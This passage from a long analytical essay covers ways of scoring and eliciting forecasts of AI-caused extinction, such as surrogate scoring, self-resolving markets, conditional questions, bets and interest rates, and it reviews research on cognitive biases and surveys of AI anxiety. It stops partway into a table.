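The XPT used this kind of pairing, and participants who predicted others' forecasts well tended to give lower estimates of extinction risk. Part of this correlation may come from the method rather than from the low estimates being more accurate. People often assume that others think as they do. Someone who puts the risk at 30% and expects similar answers from everyone else will badly mispredict a group whose median is 1% or 6%, whatever the true risk is. So far, accuracy on questions about real events has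 shown no such link with risk estimates.

### A vote reported as a probability

The Forecasting Research Institute itself once mistook a forecast of what people will think for a forecast of what will happen. An early LEAP survey described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030 and asked panelists what percentage of the panel would choose each description as the best match at the end of 2030. The experts' average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. The blogger titotal pointed out that the panelists had forecast a share of votes, not the probability of a scenario, and the institute then corrected its description.

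The share of panelists expected to choose an outcome can differ widely from the probability of that outcome. One panelist might be certain that progress will be moderate but expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid. Another might see a 23% chance of progress so fast that every panelist would choose "rapid", and otherwise expect nobody to. Both should answer 23%, though the first gives rapid progress no chance. A forecast share equals a probability only if the forecaster expects the panel to be unanimous and right. LEAP's later question about AGI avoids the problem by asking for the probability that a majority of the panel will agree, which either happens or doesn't.

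### Correcting for an unreliable stand-in

Sometimes the true outcome can't be measured soon enough, but a rough substitute can. Suppose the question is whether an AI system can do an accountant's job. A full trial would take years, but a quick test would give a result tomorrow. The test fails 20% of the systems that can do the job and passes 10% of those that can't. Scoring forecasts directly against the test result would reward people for predicting the test's mistakes.

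Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, showed how to remove this bias when the error rates are known. Let S₁ be the ordinary score for a forecast if the true answer is yes, and S₀ the score if it is no. Let e₁ be the chance that the stand-in says no when the truth is yes, and e₀ the chance that it says yes when the truth is no. The organiser needs two new scores, A for when the stand-in says yes and B for when it says no, that average out to the true score in either case:

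(1 − e₁)A + e₁B = S₁

e₀A + (1 − e₀)B = S₀

Solving the two equations gives

A = [(1 − e₀)S₁ − e₁S₀] / (1 − e₀ − e₁)

B = [(1 − e₁)S₀ − e₀S₁] / (1 − e₀ − e₁).

A forecaster who says 70% would get a Brier score of 0.09 if the system can do the job and 0.49 if it can't. With the error rates above, A is −0.024 and B is 0.547. If the system can do the job, it passes the quick test 80% of the time, so the average score is 0.8 × −0.024 + 0.2 × 0.547 = 0.09. If it can't, the average is 0.49. Both averages match the Brier scores, so forecasters still expect their best score when they report what they believe, just as they would with the true outcome.

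The formula makes each score depend more on luck. The two possible scores are now 0.57 apart instead of 0.40. If both error rates were 45%, they would be 4 apart, and the organiser would need a great many questions for the luck to average out. If the error rates add up to 100%, the stand-in gives no information about the true outcome, and the formula divides by zero.

When nobody knows the error rates, Liu and Chen use another person's answer as the stand-in and estimate the error rates from how often people agree. Suppose the true answer is yes to 40% of a large set of questions, and people make mistakes at the rates above. One randomly chosen person will say yes 38% of the time, two will both say yes 26% of the time, and three will all say yes 21% of the time. An analyst can work out the error rates knowing only these three percentages and whether yes or no is the more common true answer.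 Without that last fact, honest reports look the same as reports in which everybody swaps yes and no.

Liu, Gordon and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Markets*, describe their project, which asked people to forecast whether thousands of social science findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. Researchers would repeat only a few hundred of the studies, and the results would take about a year. Surrogate scores allowed the organisers to pay prizes every month, and participation rose.

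That project had many similar questions, some of which were eventually answered, but forecasts of extinction have neither advantage. The method also assumes that people make mistakes independently. If everyone relied on the same bad source, they would always agree, and the analyst could conclude that they never erred. An external proxy, such as a warning sign, doesn't help either, because someone would have to observe extinctions to learn how often the sign fails to appear before one.

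A simpler related method, proxy scoring, treats the group's average forecast as if it were the truth. Wang, Liu and Chen describe it in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019). The recommended version first moves the average away from 50%, since averages of many people's forecasts tend to be too cautious. For extinction forecasts, the adjustment the organiser chose beforehand could determine who scores best. Squaring the odds, a common adjustment, turns an average of 3% into about 0.1%, so a forecaster who said 0.1% would get the best score.

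### Markets that settle themselves

An ordinary prediction market pays its traders when the outcome is known. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed one that pays them according to the final forecast instead. Traders arrive one at a time, see every earlier forecast and enter their own. After each forecast the market closes with some small fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last. If the last trader says r, a trader who moved the market from p to q earns

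r ln(q/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

This is the improvement in the log score, averaged over yes and no outcomes as if r were the true probability. Someone who moves the forecast from 10% to 20% earns 0.13 if the last trader says 30%, and loses 0.08 if the last trader says 5%.

The last trader has seen every earlier forecast and has some information of their own, so they should know more than anyone before them. An earlier trader who is honest should expect the final forecast, on average, to match their own belief. But earlier traders may be tempted to mislead the last one, since traders can earn more when the final forecast is close to certain. Srinivasan and colleagues prevent this by paying a flat fee to the last several traders. Everyone whose pay depends on the final forecast is then followed by enough independent traders to cancel the effect of a false report.

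The proof needs strong assumptions. Traders must be rational and indifferent to risk, start from the same prior opinion, and know all this about each other. Each must also have private information that is independent of the others' once the truth is fixed. Everyone could still repeat the opening forecast, but they would all earn nothing because nobody would have improved on anybody else's forecast. Srinivasan and colleagues say the most important next step is to test the design on real people.

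The XPT suggests that the assumptions fit extinction badly. People who start from the same prior and honestly exchange their estimates should end up agreeing, but after months of argument the superforecasters and AI experts still differed by a factor of eight. Much of what they know also comes from the same few reports and essays, so later traders may add little independent information. In a self-resolving market on extinction, the payouts could depend mainly on whether a worried person or a sceptic happened to trade last.

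*Save 2050* (2026) proposes combining peer-based scores with regular interim scoring for predictions on subjects as vague as the world order in 2050. A language model would first turn each prediction into a precise question. Interim scores would at least keep forecasters interested. But until events start to settle the question, they mostly reward people for predicting how opinion will move next.

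### Early questions that would change a long-range estimate

Another approach keeps real outcomes but chooses nearer ones. An early question is useful if its answer would change people's estimate of the distant event. One way to measure this is the value of information, which Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, define as the expected fall in uncertainty:

VOI = H(p) − qH(p₁) − (1 − q)H(p₀)

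Here p is the current probability estimate for the distant event, and q is the chance that the early event happens. The estimate becomes p₁ if the early event happens and p₀ if it doesn't. The function H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x) measures the uncertainty of a probability x in bits. It is 1 when x is 50% and 0 when x is 0% or 100%.

Suppose someone puts the risk of extinction from AI at 3% and considers two early events.

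| Early event | Its chance | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't | Value in bits | Share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fairly likely warning sign | 10% | 12% | 2% | 0.014 | 7% |
| A very unlikely disaster | 0.1% | 50% | 2.95% | 0.0016 | 0.8% |

Asking about the warning sign is worth nine times as much as asking about the disaster because the warning sign has a reasonable chance of happening, even though the disaster would be far more alarming.

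In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) used this idea to find better questions about AI risk. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, and asked each to name events that were at least 10% likely and would greatly change their estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100. The interviewees usually built a chain of events, one by about 2030 and others by 2050 and 2070. The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their minds.

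The researchers compared 13 of the questions from the interviews with ten of the most popular AI questions on forecasting platforms, and nine of the 13 were more informative than all ten. The most informative question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and the response would be ineffectual. Its answer would remove about 6% of the superforecasters' uncertainty about extinction. Another question, whose answer would remove 3.6%, was whether by 2030 AI systems in some country would do something like keep 5% of adults from voting in a national election, or freeze the assets of 1% of the population for over a year. The best platform question would remove less than 0.3%. Among questions that close by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

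The comparison was a little unfair to the platforms, because their users choose questions that interest them, not ones that bear on extinction. The ratings also came from only eight people, who spent no more than a minute on each forecast. They were guessing how they would react to news that hasn't arrived. McCaslin and colleagues want to check from 2030 whether people change their minds as they said they would. Even the best question would leave about 94% of the uncertainty. Since August 2024, Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) has let the public forecast extinction by 2100 together with the four most informative early questions.

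A question whose answer would change one person's mind may not bring two people closer to agreement. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the project with 22 participants described earlier, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues looked for questions that would narrow the gap between two groups. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Such questions are hard to find because, if both groups give an early event the same chance, neither can expect its own estimate to rise or fall on average, so the expected gap between them stays the same. They can expect the gap to narrow only if they disagree about how likely the early event is.

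Suppose the worried group gives some event by 2030 a 40% chance, and would move its estimate of catastrophe to 26% if the event happens and 16% if it doesn't. The sceptics give the event a 5% chance, and would move their estimate to 1% if it happens and about 0.07% if it doesn't. If the event's true chance is midway between the two forecasts, at 22.5%, the gap between the groups' estimates of catastrophe would be expected to shrink from 19.9 percentage points to 18. That reduction of 1.9 points is still about twice what the project's best real question could be expected to achieve.

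Interviewing two dozen people and writing 75 questions is expensive, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest using language models to do some of the work. Dai and colleagues tested eight models. For each of 293 past questions from the betting site Polymarket, a model proposed an early question that would close within a given 30-day period. The researchers then measured how far the market price moved around the time the early question's answer became known. The average movement was 0.016 bits for Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the eight, compared with 0.007 for a moment picked at random and 0.129 for the largest price movement, picked with hindsight. Only three of the models did significantly better than random timing.

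Small differences in a question's wording greatly changed its score. One market was on whether the jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by the end of the year. One model's question about whether police would identify or arrest a suspect scored 0.135 bits. Another model's question required an arrest and formal charges, which came four days later, and it scored 0.002 bits because the price had already moved. Newer models may well do better, but the method needs a market price that reacts to news, and extinction has no meaningful market price.

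### Why nobody can collect on extinction

A prediction market share that pays a dollar if humanity goes extinct is worthless to its owner, since nobody will be there to pay or spend the dollar. Its price will therefore be close to zero whatever traders believe. The opposite share, which pays a dollar if people are still alive in 2100, will also have a low price. At an interest rate of 3%, a guaranteed dollar 74 years from now is worth about 11 cents today, so the share would sell for about that much even if traders were certain that humanity would survive. Someone who didn't account for interest could mistake that price for a forecast of extinction.

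Two people can get around the first problem if the optimist pays in advance. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone. If AI hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation. If it has, Yudkowsky will have had the chance to spend the $100 beforehand.

Without interest, Yudkowsky gains on average if the chance of such an end is above 50%. If he could safely earn 2% a year above inflation, the $100 would grow to about $129 by 2030, and the break-even probability would fall to about 35%. The bet shows at most whether each man's estimate in 2017 was above or below break-even, not whether Yudkowsky's was 40% or 95%. With only $100 at stake, either of them may also have cared more about making a point than about the money.

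Caplan also has to trust Yudkowsky to pay. A person who expects extinction has good reason to spend the money and may have none left when the debt comes due, which makes large bets of this kind hard to arrange. The terms also amount to a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation. Anyone who could borrow from a bank at a lower rate would do better to do that, since a bank can't collect after extinction either.

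### What interest rates might show

If every loan is partly a bet on the future, interest rates might reveal what investors expect from AI. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish made this argument in 2023. People who expect AI to make them much richer have less reason to save today, and so do people who expect it to kill them. In both cases lenders should demand higher rates. A standard formula from economics, with extinction added, is

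r = ρ + θg + δ,

where r is the interest rate after inflation, ρ is people's impatience and g is the expected growth in what they consume. The number θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them, and δ is the yearly risk of extinction. With ρ at 1%, θ at 1 and growth of 2%, the rate should be 3%. If investors expected growth of 15% a year, it should be 16%. In early 2023, people who lent to the US government for 30 years accepted less than 2%. The three concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI soon, whether it turned out well or badly.

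One reply is that prices may not account for transformative AI, because they reflect only what traders know, and few traders had studied AI in early 2023. Defenders of the argument answer that anyone who knows better can make money by betting that rates will rise. That bet makes money if other investors come to agree before transformative AI arrives. If they don't, someone who expects extinction gains only by borrowing and spending, and few people can borrow large sums for 30 years without collateral.

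AI could also make people save more. Workers who expect to lose their jobs to machines have good reason to put money aside, and people who expect the owners of capital to get all the benefits have good reason to buy capital. Both would push interest rates down. Government debt, inflation and the cost of building data centres also affect rates, so a rise wouldn't show that investors had started to expect AGI.

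The argument is also a much better test of some forecasts than of others. A 50% chance of extinction within three years should add more than 20 percentage points to short-term interest rates, an unmistakable rise. The XPT experts' 3% by 2100 comes to about 0.04% a year, and the superforecasters' 0.38% to about 0.005%. Bond prices move by more than that on an ordinary day, so they can't help anyone choose between the two.

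## Whether reasoning about extinction distorts judgement

Bets, markets and peer-based scores all rely on what people already think about extinction, so they would be of little use if the subject made people judge badly. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008) lists about ten ways in which it might. Yudkowsky notes that nobody had yet run experiments on the psychology of existential risk, so he relied on experiments about other things, such as judging how likely a woman was to be a bank teller or deciding how much to pay to save birds from drowning. He called the results robust, but psychologists have since repeated some of the experiments with more mixed results.

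Some of these biases would change how likely extinction seems, and so affect forecasts. Others would change only how bad it seems, or how much people want to spend on preventing it.

### Detailed stories seem likelier

Adding a detail to a prediction can't make it more likely, because the detail has to come true as well, but people often think it does. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had 88 students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about discrimination, and 89% thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Professional analysts made a similar mistake at a forecasting congress. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off relations in 1983. Another group gave higher estimates for the chance that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland.

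Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated a later version of the Linda experiment with 1,032 people. Those asked how many of 100 people like Linda were bank tellers said 10 on average, and those asked about bank tellers who were also feminists said 19. But the effect disappeared for a second character, James, a college dropout from a bohemian family. The average was 18 for Republicans and 15 for Republicans who were also artists. *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy* describes the conjunction fallacy as robust across many populations and tasks, but the James result suggests that it also depends on the story.

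AI researchers as a group seem to have made the same mistake when they rated extinction through loss of control over AI as more likely than extinction through AI of any kind. Readers of a long scenario such as *AI 2027* may also make it, because they can find each step plausible and forget to multiply the probabilities. If each of seven steps has a 90% chance of happening given the earlier ones, the chance that all seven happen is only about 48%.

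People tend to make the opposite error with dangers that could come about in several ways. If there are seven independent routes to a disaster, each with a 10% chance, the chance that at least one leads to it is 52%, and people tend to guess lower. Someone could therefore overrate one detailed story about AI and still underrate the total risk. Detail also makes reassuring stories seem more likely. Yudkowsky's example is a plan in which a UN commission develops a dangerous technology first and keeps it from spreading until a defence is ready. This sounds safer than a vague hope, although every part of the plan could fail.

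Listing the ways something could happen may also make it seem more likely. Karmarkar (2022) cites studies in which this happened with fatal natural events, product failures and patients' chances of survival. However, Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues found that listing typical examples made no difference and that listing unusual ones lowered people's estimates (*Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*). If that holds for extinction, listing unusual ways AI might kill everyone would make readers less worried.

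A question's answer options also affect forecasts, because people who don't know what to think tend to spread their probability evenly over them. Such a person starts near a 50% chance of extinction if the options are "extinction" and "no extinction", but near 20% if survival is split into four options. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a preregistered replication, found this effect in most of the original study's scenarios, though it was weaker than in that study.

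### A danger with no precedent

People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. In a 1978 study, participants thought that accidents killed as many people as disease, although disease actually killed about 16 times as many. A follow-up found that such errors closely matched how often two newspapers reported each cause of death.

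Yudkowsky expects people to underrate the risk of human extinction because nobody can remember it happening. He compares them to people on flood plains who treat the worst flood they have seen as the worst that can happen. But nearly everyone has seen films in which machines try to wipe out humanity, and he thinks those affect people's expectations too. Availability, the tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, could therefore push estimates of AI risk in either direction, so it is hard to know which way to correct them.

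Public estimates of extinction risk seem too high to come from people who feel safe. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked people for the chance that humanity will go extinct within about a century. The median was 5% in two US samples, of 185 and 251 people, and 15% in a sample of 143 people in China, though the difference between the countries could easily be due to chance. About three-quarters of each sample gave 1% or more. However, people answered in percentages, and the XPT organisers found that such answers can fall sharply when the format changes, so they may not measure a settled belief.

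One of the team's experiments tested the effect of reasoning more carefully about extinction. Some of its 568 American participants first spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of an outcome by its stakes, using examples such as an unlikely volcanic eruption that could kill thousands. The median estimate of the probability of extinction this century was 5% among those who had the training and 12% among those who hadn't, though nobody can say which figure is closer to the truth.

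### Eighty per cent of humanity, or all of it

Scope neglect is the failure to value a problem in proportion to its size. In a 1993 study, three groups said how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds, and their average answers were $80, $78 and $88. In another study, people would pay only four times as much to remove a drinking-water risk that was 600 times as great. Yudkowsky infers that a threat to all of humanity won't move people much more than a threat to a small part of it.

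Later tests of related effects have had mixed results. *Insensitivity to the value of human life* (Fetherstonhaugh et al., 1997) found that people valued saving a fixed number of lives less when more lives were at risk overall. *Numbing or sensitization?* (Ziano, Xiao et al., 2021) repeated two of the 1997 studies with 4,799 people. Both attempts at one study succeeded, but all three attempts at the other found the reverse, a preference for saving a smaller share of those at risk. In an earlier experiment on charity, donors offered about $15 for one child and $18 for twenty, but Data Colada repeated it twice and found that donors did give more for twenty. Scope neglect is still hard to remove where it occurs. *Investigating (sequential) unit asking* describes a failed attempt to remove it by asking donors a series of questions about groups of different sizes.

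Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested attitudes to extinction among about 2,500 students and members of the public. They took their main question from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants compared no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order, from best to worst. Those who did then said which step was worse, from no catastrophe to 80% dead or from 80% dead to everyone dead. People who choose the second step think extinction is uniquely bad, because only extinction takes away the whole future.

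The researchers randomly assigned people to different versions of the question. The table shows how many chose the second step.

| Version of the question | 1,251 people, Britain | 855 people, US |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| With a reminder of the long-term future | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants live in a utopia | 77% | 67% |

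Every version raised the share in both countries, although the rise for sterility in the US could be due to chance. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people asked the plain question focus on the victims and neglect the long-term future.

The step from no deaths to 80% of people dying involves four times as many deaths as the step from 80% to everyone, so a person who counts carefully could choose it, and the plain answers shouldn't be read as scope neglect. Which answer someone gives depends mainly on how much weight they give to people who haven't been born, a moral question on which philosophers disagree. The reminder also stated that extinction would leave humanity no future, which may have hinted at the answer the researchers had in mind. People who did better on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers were somewhat more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. Reflection might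 lead people to that view, but this correlation can't establish that because nobody was randomly assigned to reflect.

The researchers also asked the plain question of people whose most important cause was reducing existential risk, recruited through an effective altruism newsletter and social media groups. Of the 28 who ranked the outcomes as expected, 24 (86%) found extinction uniquely bad, compared with about a fifth of the public. Schubert and colleagues suggest that this judgement may be what motivates people to take up the cause. Years in such groups could also produce it, and one survey isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. In either case, someone can judge extinction uniquely bad and still think it very unlikely.

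### A high probability and a low priority

Ordinary people don't seem to reason in the way that worries critics of talk about extinction, who fear that a large enough catastrophe can come to justify almost anything. When Coleman and colleagues asked Americans about extinction on its own, 63% agreed that preventing it should be society's very highest priority. But another sample, asked to rank it against seven other issues, put it sixth, below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and above only transport and car crashes.

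The team also asked people what chance of extinction this century would make preventing it the top priority. The median answer was 30% among Americans and 40% among Chinese participants, far above both groups' estimates of the actual risk. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first answered the same question about a disaster that would kill everyone in a city of one million. This made the larger stakes of extinction clearer and lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%. But when dividing resources between extinction and issues such as education, these people gave extinction no higher priority than the other participants did. The training in probabilities and stakes didn't change priorities either.

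So people do not seem to base their priorities on their stated probabilities. They may care more about people who are suffering now, or doubt that anyone knows how to spend the money well. Coleman and colleagues asked whether society could reduce the risk, and most people thought it could, but they did not ask how much good a given effort would do. These results count against the idea that a short encounter with the reasoning overrides people's judgement. They can't show what happens to the few who find it convincing and build a career on it.

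### Five headlines about AI

Another common complaint is that warnings about extinction distract people from harm AI already does, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) describes three experiments that tested this with 10,800 people, about 1,500 of them British and the rest American. Participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI's existential risks, its present harms or its benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the groups would differ only in content.

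The existential headlines did raise concern about existential risk, increasing ratings of AI's capacity to cause an existential disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The next table shows their effect on ratings of present harms.

| Rating of present harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI can cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
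| They are likely (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact would be large (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the +0.18 result was clearly significant after correcting for the number of tests, and it goes against the distraction theory. The −0.42 result narrowly missed significance, and the third and largest experiment did not replicate it. In every group in that experiment, people also thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

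The result is good evidence that worry about extinction doesn't automatically push out other worries. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that it leaves open whether governments and funders, who have limited money and staff, neglect present harms in favour of distant ones. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds that attention to present harms has held steady or grown as discussion of extinction increased. That counts against a large distraction effect, although attention to present harms might have grown faster without the discussion.

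Hoes and Gilardi can be confident that the headlines caused the changes because they assigned them at random, but this design limited them to testing a very small dose. Participants read for a few minutes about something they hadn't chosen to read about, then answered questions in the same survey. Someone who has worked on AI risk for ten years has read thousands of such pieces, made friends who share the worry and perhaps come to depend on it for a salary. A rise of a quarter of a point might fade by the next day, or it might grow with each exposure up to some ceiling. The experiments also can't show whether the headlines made anyone's view of existential risk less accurate, since nobody knows the right rating.

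### Calm groups and worried groups

Other people affect whether someone treats a danger as real. In an experiment that Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968, smoke entered a room where people were waiting. Of those who were alone, 75% reported it. If people in groups of three had acted independently at that rate, at least one would have reported the smoke 98% of the time, but only 38% of the groups did. When two of the three were actors who ignored the smoke, the remaining person reported it 10% of the time. Each person looked to the others to judge whether there was an emergency, and saw people trying to look calm.

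Yudkowsky uses this to explain why so few people act on existential risks. The same habit would have the opposite effect in a group where everybody is alarmed, because a newcomer who looks around for guidance will see alarm. Numbers can also spread this way. In another experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median guess was 25% for those who saw 10 and 45% for those who saw 65. Since an irrelevant number shifted these guesses, a respected colleague's estimate of extinction risk probably shifts other people's estimates too.

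The XPT gives only limited support to the idea that groups make their members more extreme. Its experts spent part of the tournament only among other experts, yet the median AI specialist's estimate of the probability of extinction from AI halved. One participant, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, suspected that strong team identities had made both sides more stubborn. But the teams were temporary and made up largely of strangers, who have less to lose by disagreeing than people who share an office, a social circle and a cause.

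### People who rate every danger high

XPT participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high ones for biological dangers and nuclear weapons. Since these are different technologies, something about the forecasters seems to affect their estimates.

The correlation could reflect a general disposition. Some people may expect the worst of everything or never write a probability below 1%, while others may expect everything to turn out fine or be happy to write 0.001%. But such a disposition should also affect estimates of extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids, and the experts and superforecasters agreed almost exactly on those. It may still explain differences between individuals within each group.

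Shared background assumptions fit the asteroid result better. Someone who thinks that governments handle new technology badly and that civilisation would struggle to recover from a severe disaster should rate AI, engineered pathogens and nuclear war as more dangerous than someone who thinks the reverse. They would have no reason to rate an asteroid impact as more likely. Some of the dangers are also connected, because AI might help someone to make a pathogen. A correlation that arises in this way isn't a bias. The high estimates are all right or all wrong, depending on whether the shared assumptions are right.

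Self-selection could also produce the correlation. The specialists' median for extinction was seven to eight times the superforecasters' for both AI and nuclear weapons. If experts as a whole were higher on both, mixing the two groups would create a correlation across the tournament even if neither group showed one on its own. One commenter on the announcement argued that joining was an odder choice for experts than for superforecasters, who already spent their spare time on forecasting. The experts who joined may have been unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea of extinction this century. The commenter suggested testing this by giving participants a personality test.

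These explanations can all be partly true, but researchers could separate them. They could check the correlation within each group, which would remove the effect of mixing the groups. They could also ask the same people about ordinary risks with known rates, such as dying in a car accident. People with a gloomy disposition should overrate those risks too, but a particular view of governments and technology should not have that effect. Finally, they could ask how likely humanity would be to recover from a disaster that killed half of all people. If the correlation disappeared among people who gave similar answers, a shared assumption about recovery would be the most likely cause.

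Months of debate in the XPT changed few minds. Yudkowsky describes experiments in which people with strong political views spent more effort attacking arguments they disliked than arguments they liked, and became more extreme after seeing balanced material. Something similar may have happened in the tournament, but people who have thought about a question for years have usually met the main arguments already, and have less reason to change their minds when they hear them again. The sceptics also changed their views about as little as the worried participants did, so we can't tell from this which side's judgement is worse.

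Tetlock found that nuclear specialists exaggerated the danger of proliferation less than generalists did. Although it comes from another field, this is the best evidence that long engagement with a danger does not always lead people to exaggerate it.

### What individual cases can show

A news report can establish that violence or a breakdown occurred in a group preoccupied with AI risk. Letters or testimony may establish that the person involved gave that risk as a reason. But a report can't show that the preoccupation made either more likely, because that requires a comparison with people who don't share it.

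Suppose 20,000 people think about AI risk most days, and two of them commit a serious violent crime in a given year, a rate of one in 10,000. To interpret that rate, a researcher would need to compare it with the rate among people of the same age, sex and mental health who are equally absorbed in something else, such as a political cause. If the two rates are the same, the cases are no evidence that thinking about AI risk makes violence more likely than other preoccupations do. Even a higher rate among those who think about AI risk could mean that the group attracts people who were already troubled. Reporters also look for striking cases and have no reason to write about the other 19,998 people.

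### Why naming a bias doesn't refute a forecast

The essay *Paranoia, Cognitive Biases, and Catastrophic Thought Patterns* attributes extreme fears about AI to paranoia, obsessive thinking and projection, but gives no data. Even if it is right about some people, AI could still be dangerous, because the danger depends on what AI systems can do and how people use them. Yudkowsky similarly argues that nobody can work out the chance of an asteroid impact by criticising disaster novels.

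Critics can also find a bias to explain any opinion. They can attribute a forecast of 20% to vivid stories and alarmed friends, or a forecast of 0.1% to the lack of precedents and calm colleagues. Knowing about biases can make people worse at reasoning if they look for them only in those who disagree with them. In the experiments on political views, the people who knew most about politics were especially good at dismissing unwelcome arguments.

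To correct a forecast for bias, a reader needs to know the size of the bias as well as its direction. If someone's past estimates of rare risks had averaged twice the actual rate, halving their next one would be reasonable. Nobody has such a record for extinction. A reader who suspects a bias but doesn't know its size can only give the forecast less weight and rely more on other evidence, rather than assume the risk is zero. The suspected bias matters most when a forecast rests on personal judgement alone, and much less when the forecaster has set out an argument that others can check.

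A suspected bias can still hint at where to look for a mistake. Anyone who suspects the conjunction fallacy in a scenario about AI has to list the details that make it unlikely, and others can then dispute those details. Yudkowsky examined one of his own forecasts in a similar way. He had given a 90% chance that someone would develop AI between 2005 and 2025, with 2018 as the most likely year, but later called this gibberish because he could no longer explain how he had got such precise numbers.

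### A study that would separate cause from selection

To find out whether years of reasoning about extinction distort judgement, researchers would have to measure people's judgement before they start. They could work with a course or fellowship on AI risk that has more qualified applicants than places, and choose among the applicants by lottery. They could offer the others a place on an equally demanding course that doesn't involve extinction, such as one on AI and copyright. The two groups would differ only by chance at the outset, so researchers could attribute a later difference in average judgement to the courses and what followed from them.

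If the first group's estimates of extinction rose from 3% to 10% by the end, its members might have become biased or might have learned something, so the study would also need measures of judgement with known right answers. Participants could forecast several hundred short-range events, some about AI and some not, to show whether the first group came to overrate dangers in particular. They could estimate risks with known rates, and give probabilities for both a detailed scenario and a vaguer one that includes it. They could also grade pairs of equally flawed arguments, one for a high risk and one for a low one. People whose judgement had become distorted would be easier on the argument they agreed with. Everyone would repeat these tests after six months, two years and five years, including those who had lost interest.

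Such a study would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, if all the lottery winners engaged deeply with the subject and none of the losers did. But some winners would drop the subject, and some losers would take it up on their own. If 80% of winners and 40% of losers ended up deeply engaged, the difference between the groups would shrink to 0.08 standard deviations, and the study would need about 2,450 people in each. Even then, the result would apply only to people who had wanted to take a course on AI risk.

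## What has been measured of distress about AI and extinction

Someone can reason well about extinction and still feel miserable about it. The many surveys that seem to bear on this measured four different things: whether people call AI worrying, whether they are anxious about jobs or keeping up, whether they fear that AI will take over or kill everyone, and whether they have symptoms a doctor would treat. A person can tell a pollster that AI might end humanity and still sleep well and go to work as usual, or lie awake worrying about losing their job without ever thinking about extinction.

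In *Artificial intelligence anxiety*, Jo (2026) reviewed the research for psychiatrists and concluded that AI anxiety is not an established diagnosis and that there is little evidence it causes psychiatric symptoms. Only one of the five kinds of AI anxiety in the review concerns human survival. Jo advises clinicians to look for consequences such as lost sleep, social withdrawal and worse performance at work, and to judge whether the fear is out of proportion to the threat. This is hard to judge for extinction because experts disagree about the size of the threat.

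### Worry as an opinion

Most polls measure only the first of the four. *What's scaring people about AI?*, by Travis M., surveyed 403 people in the United States in October 2025. It found that 55% were highly concerned about AI's effects on society and 35% about its effects on their own lives. Only 2.4% were more worried for themselves than for society. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control worried them most. Twelve traits, including age, income, politics and self-rated knowledge of AI, together explained only 8% of the differences in concern. Only ten respondents called themselves experts, too few to show how experts feel.

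Futurism reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of more than 4,400 adults in which 71% worried that AI would put too many people permanently out of work. This doesn't show that 71% of Americans suffer from anxiety. *Artificial Intelligence Attitudes Inventory (AIAI)*, which describes a questionnaire developed with 604 Americans, found that attitudes to AI were only weakly related to psychological distress. It also found that positive and negative attitudes are separate, so the same person can hold both strongly.

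### Anxiety scales with little about extinction

For *Translation and validation of the artificial intelligence anxiety scale in German*, Hajek, Zwar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 3,270 adults in Germany in January 2025. Participants rated their agreement with the scale's 21 statements from 1 to 7 and completed standard questionnaires on symptoms of anxiety and depression. The average AI anxiety score was 69.6 out of 147, or 3.3 per statement, slightly below the midpoint of 4.

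| Compared with AI anxiety | Correlation | Share of variation in common |
|---|---|---|
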